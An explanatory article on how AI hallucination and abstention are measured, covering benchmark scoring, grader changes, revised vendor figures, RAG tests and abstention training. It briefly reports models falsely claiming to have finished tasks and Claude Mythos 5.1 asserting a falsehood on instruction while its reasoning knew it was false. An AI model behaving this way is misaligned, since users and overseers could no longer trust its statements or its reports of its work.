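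At the other extreme, a very weak model can have a very low hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%, so about 99% of its responses that weren't correct were abstentions or partial answers. The rate doesn't show how accurate the model was, but Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy generally rises with size among open models, so a model this small probably knew few of the answers. If it got 3% right, for example, it would have got about 1% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 96%, for a net score of 2.

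A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn full marks on the 5% of the company's Intelligence Index that rewards avoiding hallucinations. On version 1.1, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three. Its accuracy therefore can't have been much above 48%, or its net score would have been higher than Fable 5.1's.

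The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't give the right one. This is useful to a company that sends declined questions to a search tool or a human expert, since questions the model answers wrongly are never sent on. But the rate is based on different questions for each model. For a knowledgeable model, they are the hardest ones, including those where it has learned something false, so two models' rates may not measure the same kind of failure.

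### Anthropic's own results

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, on the public AA-Omniscience questions. The model abstained less often than Mythos 5, and the extra correct and wrong answers roughly cancelled out. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the error bars, and above every other Claude model's.

Artificial Analysis found the same pattern in the versions for general use. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's, and its share of wrong answers was also about 1.8 points higher. If the change came mainly from answering more questions, the extra answers were right about half the time, which leaves the net score unchanged. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would have scored about four points lower than Fable 5.

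The score of 0.57, presumably 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, is puzzling because Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the full set of 6,000 questions. Jackson and colleagues had chosen the 600 public questions so that scores on them would be close to those on the full set. With 600 questions, chance accounts for a difference of at most about 7 points either way. Anthropic has no separate grade for partial answers, but these made up only around 2% of Fable 5.1's responses on the full set.

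Anthropic may have used a more lenient grader. Mythos 5.1 might also do better because its safeguards block or redirect fewer questions. Some of the published questions, or pages discussing them, may also have ended up in its training data, which runs to June 2026, seven months after Artificial Analysis released the questions. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they are a good reason not to compare Anthropic's 57 with another company's score on the full test.

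The same document also reports on other kinds of false statement. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files or earlier messages, and falsely claimed to have finished a task, less often than previous models. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than recent Claude models. It sometimes asserted that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt told it to, while identifying the claim as false in its reasoning. A closed-book quiz wouldn't detect this kind of error, because the model can produce the right answer but gives a different one when instructed to.

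### How grading can move the score

Jackson and colleagues graded responses with Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. Artificial Analysis has since changed the grader twice, to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026 and to GPT-5.6 Luna in August.

Claude Fable 5's results changed around the time of the second replacement. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 40, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave the hallucination rate as 55%. By August, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 43, and its September article put the hallucination rate at 63.6%. These figures imply that correct answers rose from about 61% to 65% of all questions and wrong answers from about 21% to 22%, while partial answers and abstentions together fell from about 17% to 13%.

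This would be expected if the new grader gave fewer partial grades and marked most of those responses correct and the rest incorrect. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a cause, and a fresh run of the model could also have changed the results. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar jump. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a rate of 50%, but the model's accuracy of 61% and net score of 37 in August imply a rate of about 62%. Fable 5 gained three points without any new version of the model, which is more than the single point that separated it from the leader in September.

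The grader's instructions also leave room for inconsistency. They require a numerical answer to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but accept "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. "100.2 million" is correct if the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct if the reference answer is "28". "1.5" is incorrect for version 1.5.0 of a software library because it is incomplete, although the partial grade seems designed for such cases. These distinctions affect the net score because a partial answer scores zero and a wrong one loses a point.

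The instructions also count a response as an abstention if it says it doesn't know and then names two possible people. That seems fair to users, who can see the doubt, but a model could use it to mention its best guess without risking a penalty.

Some published figures look like mistakes. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus, in its reasoning mode, with a hallucination rate of 0%. At launch, the company had reported 48% for the model. The two settings may differ, but that would probably not remove every wrong answer on a test of 6,000 questions. Missing or faulty data seems more likely.

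Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. Artificial Analysis corrected faulty questions for version 1.1 but hasn't published an estimate of how many remain. Suppose that 3% are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, that the grader marks every answer to them wrong, and that models attempt them as often as other questions. Faulty questions would then account for about 1.9 of Carbon's 4.6 percentage points of wrong answers, or two-fifths of its apparent errors, but only about an eighth of Fable 5.1's. So a small number of faulty questions could hide much of the difference between two very careful models.

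GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is another possible source of bias, because the wording may suit OpenAI's models. It didn't guarantee them a good score. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at launch, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies that about 49% of its responses were wrong, for a net score of around −10.

Scores for Anthropic's newest models also measure a system rather than a single model. When a safety filter flags a question, the system can pass it to an older Claude model. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index for Fable 5, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Testing the whole system is right for people who use the public product, but it makes the scores a slightly noisier measure of how much Fable 5 itself knows.

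### OpenAI's changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders can at least reconstruct the counts behind an AA-Omniscience score. Developers also publish hallucination rates from internal tests, which are harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, and found that the rates had changed twice by the next evening:

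| Version of the launch page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction from Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copies, early afternoon | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |
| Copy from 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 79% |
| The next evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test setup, and that its changes were meant to give the best estimate. But a few points is a lot for a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, noted that the system card didn't give the number of test items. Rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean 21 errors and 10 on a test of 500 items, a difference that could be chance, but 210 and 100 on a test of 5,000, which would need another explanation.

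Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience was 51% at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model reason longest, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by four points, so Astra didn't lower its rate simply by withholding correct answers. If its net score at maximum effort was close to the 43 and 44 it got at lower effort settings, about 19% of all its responses were wrong.

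Even 19% is more than four times OpenAI's 4.2%. The two tests probably use different questions and may use different denominators, so neither figure disproves the other. Astra improved greatly over GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, which is a safer conclusion than any single rate for Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. Publishing the numbers of correct, wrong and declined responses would also help, because anyone could then calculate the hallucination rate with the denominator they need.

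## Telling an informed answer from an unsupported one

Error penalties and risk-coverage curves use the same grades as accuracy, so they can't separate lucky guesses from informed answers either. To find out what an answer is based on, a tester has to change something the model relies on, such as the question, the documents or the answer options, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

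### How much luck a score can hide

Take a test of 100 questions with four options each. A model knows the answers to 40 of them and picks at random on the other 60. Its expected number of correct answers is

$$40+60\times\tfrac14=55$$

Its expected accuracy is therefore 55%, and 15 of the 55 correct answers, or 27%, are correct by luck. Its net score is 55 − 45 = 10, and each lucky answer adds as much to that score as an informed one.

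If all the guesses are blind, there is about one lucky hit for every three wrong answers, so the estimated number of known answers is 55 − 45/3 = 40. This calculation, the same as the old exam deduction, estimates how many answers the model knew, but not which ones. Chance alone will often move the estimate by several points (its 95% range here is about 31 to 49).

Models don't always guess blindly, though, and then the estimate can be badly off. The model below knows 40 answers in every row.

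| What it does on the other 60 questions | Expected correct | Estimated number known |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly on all of them | 55 | 40 |
| Rules out two options each time, then guesses | 70 | 60 |
| Has a false belief on 20 and guesses blindly on 40 | 50 | 33 |

A risk-coverage curve can hint at guessing. If the confidence scores put the 40 known answers first, the risk stays at zero up to 40% coverage and then climbs to 45% at full coverage. Three-quarters of the last 60 answers are wrong, which is what blind guessing among four options would produce. But the curve can't show whether the 15 correct answers in that group were lucky guesses or came from partial knowledge.

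What counts as support also depends on the task. A chatbot without search can draw only on what it learned in training. A tool that answers questions about a company's contracts is supposed to use the contracts, so an answer from memory is unsupported, even if it is correct and the model learned it from a good source.

### Questions with no right answer

Asking questions that have no correct answer is one way to rule out lucky guesses. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions. In its opening example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a model could give a definite dose only by making up the weight.

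The team shortlisted 82 existing datasets and ended up with 20, some of which it modified. The questions fall into six groups: those whose answer nobody knows, those with a false premise, those whose answer has changed since the model's training, those about matters of opinion, those that lack a necessary detail, and those whose meaning is unclear. For mathematics and science, the team copied problems from popular tests and deleted everything before the final question.

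The datasets also contain answerable questions, because otherwise a model could do well by always abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reran the benchmark with 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. A model that always abstained would catch every unanswerable question but make the right decision on fewer than half of the prompts.

The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A response could count as an abstention even if it only expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses. It matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models don't mean much.

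Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Making the model bigger hardly helped. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length before answering. Two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, did better on answerable problems than the ordinary models they were built from, but surprisingly, their abstention was 24% worse on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens up to 4,096 improved its accuracy but left its abstention the same or made it worse. The written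 reasoning often included doubts that the final answer omitted.

That comparison covers only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The team got mixed results when it varied o1's reasoning effort. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward can improve abstention. So the 2025 finding is better read as a side effect of how developers trained those models than as an inherent effect of reasoning.

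In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models competition-style mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact. One problem involved evaluating an expression that contained an undefined operation. The researchers instructed the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models gave that reply on 17% to 54% of the problems, with larger models generally doing better. On an easier set of altered word problems, the range was 31% to 82%.

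Some failures were confident errors in which the model invented a missing detail. In others, the model kept reasoning without settling on an answer until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an immediate answer, the model abstained correctly at least once in more than half of the cases where it had run out of tokens. A simple classifier applied to the models' activations could also tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. The models had often detected that a problem was flawed but still answered it.

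A method that monitored those internal signs and nudged the model towards abstaining raised the best model's abstention rate from 54% to 78%. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1.5 points, which supports the idea that the signs contained usable information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures separately whether a model notices that a condition is missing and whether it abstains.

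A model can also abstain correctly by luck. The best model in Liu and colleagues' study abstained on 54% of the unsolvable problems but gave a correct reason on only 48%. In roughly one in nine of these abstentions, then, it was right to decline but did not identify what was wrong with the problem. Asking the model for its reason catches these cases with little extra effort.

These tests show whether a model notices that a question can't be answered, which is different from noticing that it doesn't know the answer. A model could ask for the dog's weight every time and still invent birthdays. The tests also rely on altered questions, and *EARS* (2026) points out that these may not reflect what users naturally ask, or the limits that make a request impossible for a particular system to fulfil. A word problem with its first three sentences missing is probably easier to recognize as unanswerable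 than a customer's question that leaves out one relevant date.

### Documents that don't contain the answer

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the evidence. This suits systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model answers from passages found by searching a collection of documents.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems on the 1,000 questions of *SimpleQA Verified*, asking each question three times. Every system was given the same collection of documents, built for the study with one web document per question. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and an abstention earned 0, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. The scoring was applied afterwards, and the systems were not told about it.

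A check by do Rosario and colleagues showed that 18 documents didn't contain the answers they were meant to supply. The researchers kept the corresponding questions as "canaries". A system that is supposed to answer from the documents should decline these questions, so any answer lost 4 points, even a true one. The researchers call such an answer a grounding violation, to distinguish it from a factual error.

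| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Canary tries answered (of 54) | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 | 6 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 | 6 |

The three systems were almost equally accurate on the questions they answered. But on the canary questions, Gemini answered 98% of the time, OpenAI's system 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. Gemini got 33 of its 53 canary answers right, presumably because the model had learned those facts in training. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted all 33 as successes of the retrieval system.

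It's debatable whether a true answer should lose 4 points, and the choice affects the ranking. With the penalty raised to 9, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini, 0.65 to 0.59. If true canary answers had earned the usual point, Gemini would still have been ahead, about 0.70 to 0.67. Someone who just wants the fact has no reason to mind where it came from. But Do Rosario and colleagues have private documents in mind, such as contracts and medical records, where a model's memory holds nothing useful and the same habit would produce fabrications. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

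All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, though their company's product came last on the main score and they released the full logs. The OpenAI and Gemini systems were explicitly told to decline when the documents had no answer, while CustomGPT.ai's platform didn't pass on such an instruction. Gemini still answered nearly every canary. The test had only 18 questions, and repeating them doesn't enlarge the sample. The gap between Gemini and the other two systems is far too large to be chance, but the other two differ by only about one question.

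A citation doesn't show that the documents support an answer. Excluding the canaries, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers in 3,000 tries, and 98% of the wrong answers cited sources. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a more direct check of support for scientific claims. A language model splits the claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, and a second model compares each condition with the evidence, sentence by sentence. If no sentence clearly supports or contradicts a condition, the method treats the evidence as missing rather than as weak support. This kind of check can show that a text supports a conclusion, but not that a model used the text to reach it.

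### Documents that contain a false answer

Misleading evidence is a harder test than missing evidence. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small open models the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, every passage came from the source of the answer. In another, none contained the answer. In a third, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one, and the other four passages didn't help. For example, in a passage about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Tami Lynn's name was replaced with that of the actress Anne Archer.

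Setiawan drew 1,000 questions from two public datasets, and 532 of them allowed a clean swap. The table shows how often the models answered when the prompt told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information:

| Passages supplied | Share of questions answered | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| All from the source of the answer | 79.3% | Answer |
| None with the answer | 1% or less | Abstain |
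| One with a false answer | 41.6% | Abstain |

The models repeated the false name or figure in 63% of their answers to the altered passages. Asking them to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the share they answered only to 37.8%. Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction makes a model check whether the passage contains enough information, and the altered passage does, although the information is false.

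These answers are informed in one sense. The model had evidence pointing to Anne Archer, and nothing in the other four passages contradicted it. A careful person with no other source might have given the same answer. The test therefore measures how far a model trusts what it reads, while the canaries measure whether it answers when it has nothing to read, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

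The models' memory did little to protect them from the altered passages. With no passages, they answered 12% of these questions correctly. With the altered passage, only 3% of the answers they gave were correct, or roughly 1% of the questions, so they usually followed the passage even where they might have known better. Setiawan counts those few correct answers as failures too, because the evidence called for abstention. But a correct answer given despite a false passage may well come from memory, rather than from a guess or proper use of the evidence.

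Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the one the model gave from memory, and abstaining if the two conflicted. That cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also cut the share of questions answered with sound passages from 79.3% to 33.4%, which would make the system close to useless.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, try to detect bad evidence with several fine-tuned versions of one model. The system answers only if one answer's lowest probability across the versions is higher than every alternative's highest. On multiple-choice questions, corrupting the context lowered the share answered from 87–92% to 65–71%. The method therefore reacts to bad evidence, but these figures don't separate the remaining answers that came from memory from those that came from the corrupted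 text.

Asking each question under several conditions helps to separate the two. These are the most likely readings of some common patterns:

| No documents | Sound document | Document with a false answer | Likely basis of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Memory |
| Right | Right | Repeats the false answer | Either, but the model defers to documents |
| Wrong | Right | Repeats the false answer | The document |
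| Wrong | Right | Abstains | The document, with some check on it |

These readings are only likely, since a lucky guess in the first column would make an answer look remembered. Setiawan's models are also far smaller than the leading ones, which might resist a false passage better or follow it more readily. Of the 200 swaps Setiawan inspected, 26 were faulty, for example because the replacement was of the wrong type. Such faults make the false passage easier to notice, so the true rate of being misled could be a bit higher.

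### The same question again

A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question has a 1 in 256 chance of being right four times in a row. If the model from the start of this section made a new guess each time, it would answer about 15 of its 60 guessed questions correctly on one try, but an average of only 0.2 correctly on all four. Counting only the questions it answered correctly every time would therefore remove nearly all the lucky answers.

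Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not reveal that it is guessing, because a model with a slight leaning towards option B may choose B every time. If B is correct, the guess will be marked right on every repeat. Wrong answers can be just as stable, so agreement among repeated answers is an imperfect signal of confidence. Changing the question slightly between repeats is a better test.

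*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026, does both. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model sees some coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the three variations in each family change the wording, the objects or the layout. The right answer can change too, so a model can't pass just by repeating itself.

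Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. To pass a family of four prompts, a model had to solve all four on each of four tries, sixteen correct answers in all. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but they passed only 85.8% of families on average. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

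The drop is smaller than random errors would cause. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The model must therefore be failing repeatedly on certain task families and almost never on the rest.

The families aren't a sample of everyday questions, because each starting prompt had to make at least one of five earlier models fail at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only prompts where a failure would look absurd. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 families include an image. Mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting mugs, account for 73% of the wrong answers, and they are a different kind of failure from inventing a fact such as a birthday. The exam does show that one correct answer is weak evidence of a dependable skill,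 even for the best models and on questions most people find easy.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact runs a benchmark with questions closer to what people ask chatbots. For the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Human reviewers marked the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

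Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. There were also a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Full Fact was right to mark consistency separately from factuality. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks is consistent, and its training data supports the answer, but that data is out of date. A chatbot that changes its answer on the day the rate changes is less consistent but more correct. When an answer changes but the facts have not, at least one version was wrong or incomplete, and a user who asked once could not know which version they got. The cause could be chance in how the model picks its words,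 an update by the developer or different search results. Twenty-two questions are enough to show that these failures happen, but too few to estimate an error rate for other questions, however many days the team repeats them.

### Different answer options

In multiple-choice tests, the tester can also replace the correct option with "none of the above". Medical exams are an obvious place to try this, because they mostly use multiple choice and because picking a familiar-looking option is a poor substitute for a diagnosis. For example, a question might ask which deficiency causes scurvy and offer vitamins A, B12, C and D. If the tester replaces "vitamin C" with "none of the above", that becomes the correct answer. Someone who knows the cause of scurvy will notice that vitamin C is missing, while someone looking for the most plausible vitamin will pick one of the other three.

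How far the score falls depends on how the model had been guessing. In these examples, the model knows 40 of 100 answers, as before:

| On the altered questions, the model | Expected correct |
|---|---|
| Uses what it knows and guesses blindly among all four options | 55 |
| Uses what it knows but otherwise never picks "none of the above" | 40 |
| Never picks "none of the above", even when it knows the answer | 0 |

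A blind guesser's expected score is the same on both versions of the questions, so a steady score doesn't prove knowledge. A better measure counts only the questions that a model gets right in both versions. A blind guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of doing that on each question, which leaves about 4 lucky answers out of 60 instead of 15.

A large fall isn't proof of ignorance either, because some of it could come from the tendency to avoid "none of the above" that Kadavath and colleagues found. To check, a tester can make a third version that keeps "vitamin C" and replaces a wrong vitamin with "none of the above". A model that has learned about scurvy should choose vitamin C in this version and "none of the above" in the version without vitamin C. The third version also helps the tester detect a model that chooses "none of the above" whenever it appears.

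Clinicians need to check the questions after the correct answer is removed. Many exam questions ask for the *best* treatment, and without that option, the second best may be a reasonable answer. Marking it wrong would make a well-informed model look as if it had been guessing.

Choosing "none of the above" differs from abstaining because it asserts that every other option is wrong. Making that judgment takes knowledge, but a model without it can still pick the right option by luck. A test that also offers "I don't know" and penalizes errors can distinguish a model that has ruled out the three vitamins listed in a question about scurvy from one that has never learned what causes the disease.

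## What happens when models are trained to abstain

If scoring by accuracy makes models guess, rewarding them differently in training should make them guess less. Researchers have tested this on small open models and found that the reward changes how often a model answers. But the trained models often also decline questions they could have answered. Having a model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold can work nearly as well as this training.

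### The best policy for a model that is 30% sure

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, often eight, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

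The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *TruthRL* (2025) uses three values: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the net score turned into a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state its confidence $q$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

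$$y-(q-y)^2$$

The table gives the expected reward for a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

| Reward in training | Answering | Saying "I don't know" | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 1, anything else 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Answer |
| Correct 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | −0.40 | 0 | Abstain |
| Correct 1, abstain −0.5, wrong −1 | −0.40 | −0.50 | Answer |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.09 if it states 30%, −0.40 if it states 100% | Not an option | Answer and state 30% |

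The third row shows that giving abstention its own reward isn't enough by itself. If a correct answer earns 1, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. With $a = -0.5$, answering is still better whenever that chance is above 25%.

The correctness term in the last row also removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. Under the Brier score alone, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. With correctness added, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p^2$, so the model always does best by giving its most likely answer. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest 30% answer would have an expected reward of −0.31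 even with the correctness term, and the deliberately wrong answer would again earn more.

### Varying the reward for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

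| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options did as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Qwen made far fewer errors but lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided, so its net score was almost the same as before training (38). With a penalty of 3 per error, its score would have risen from about −17 to 17.

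Granite stopped answering entirely at 0.3. Average accuracy seems to explain the difference between the models. Without the "I don't know" option, Granite got 47% right and Qwen 68%. Thresholds of 50% and 65% are above Granite's accuracy but below Qwen's, so only Granite would earn more by declining every question than by answering every question.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) predict that a model that gets a share $p$ of questions right will stop answering when the error penalty is above $p/(1-p)$. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right on 70% of a set of grade-school maths problems, so the predicted limit was 2.3. After training with a penalty of about 9, the model answered at most 3% of the test problems. In a single run with a penalty of about 3, slightly above the limit, it kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training.

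A model can also fail to learn to abstain. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended maths problems with an abstention reward of −0.25, its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but it never answered "I don't know". Before training, it had given that answer on only 0.03% of problems, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After further training with a reward of −0.5, the model got 35% of the maths problems right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. Results were worse when they replaced only the answers Granite had got wrong, with 21% right and 34% wrong. They suspect that this version contained too many abstentions.

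### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
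|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was wrong 37% of the time, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was no better than chance. A model that always stated 100% confidence would produce the same figures. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost removed the calibration error, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Prompting the first model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

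Elsewhere, the calibration error was less than half of what it was after training for correctness alone, but at 0.21 it was still high. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. It still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. This training lowers the confidence the model states in its errors, but someone still has to set a threshold and withhold the answers that fall below it.

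### Trained abstention against a simple threshold

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two ways of improving Qwen3-14B. One is reinforcement learning with an error penalty that matches a threshold in the prompt. The other leaves the model's answers unchanged and trains a separate selector, a fine-tuned copy of the model that estimates whether each answer is right. The system withholds answers whose estimates fall below the threshold. A baseline that needs less compute uses the original model's self-check, rescaled using 500 graded answers.

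The results average thresholds of 65% and 85%. A correct answer earns $1-t$, an error loses $t$ and an abstention scores zero.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Rescaled self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
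| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more careful than the prompt alone did, but the self-check scored higher on TriviaQA without retraining the model. The selector answered more questions than the self-check and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, every method did worse than declining every question. The comparison is a weak test of reinforcement learning because each run used only 504 questions and the results varied a lot between repeats. The selector, by contrast, learned from 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions.

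Zhang and colleagues tested trained abstention under more favorable conditions. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with *TruthRL*'s method and compared each with its original version at matched coverage on three sets of factual questions. The trained models had lower risk on average. To see why, the researchers separated the effect of giving better answers from the effect of choosing better which answers to withhold.

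Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it originally got wrong. Among the other 70, it corrects eight errors and makes three new ones. That leaves 40 − 24 − 8 + 3 = 11 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 16%. Using a threshold to withhold the same 30 answers from the original model would leave 16 errors, a risk of 23%.

The real results were similar. With semantic entropy as the confidence score, 84.6% of the answers withheld by the threshold were wrong. Of the questions the trained models declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong. So the trained models' advantage came from better answers, not from better choices about what to decline. With a weaker score based on word probabilities, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong, and comparing against that score would have made training look like a much better way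 to teach abstention.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only for accuracy and applied a threshold afterwards, using a classifier based on the models' activations. Across 27 comparisons with *TruthRL*'s method, the threshold approach had a risk about 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17. The difference in average risk came from the one reasoning model, while trained abstention did slightly better on the other two models. I would call the two methods about equal on risk, but the threshold has a practical advantage because a user can change it without retraining. Two other ways of training abstention did worse than even a threshold on the original model.

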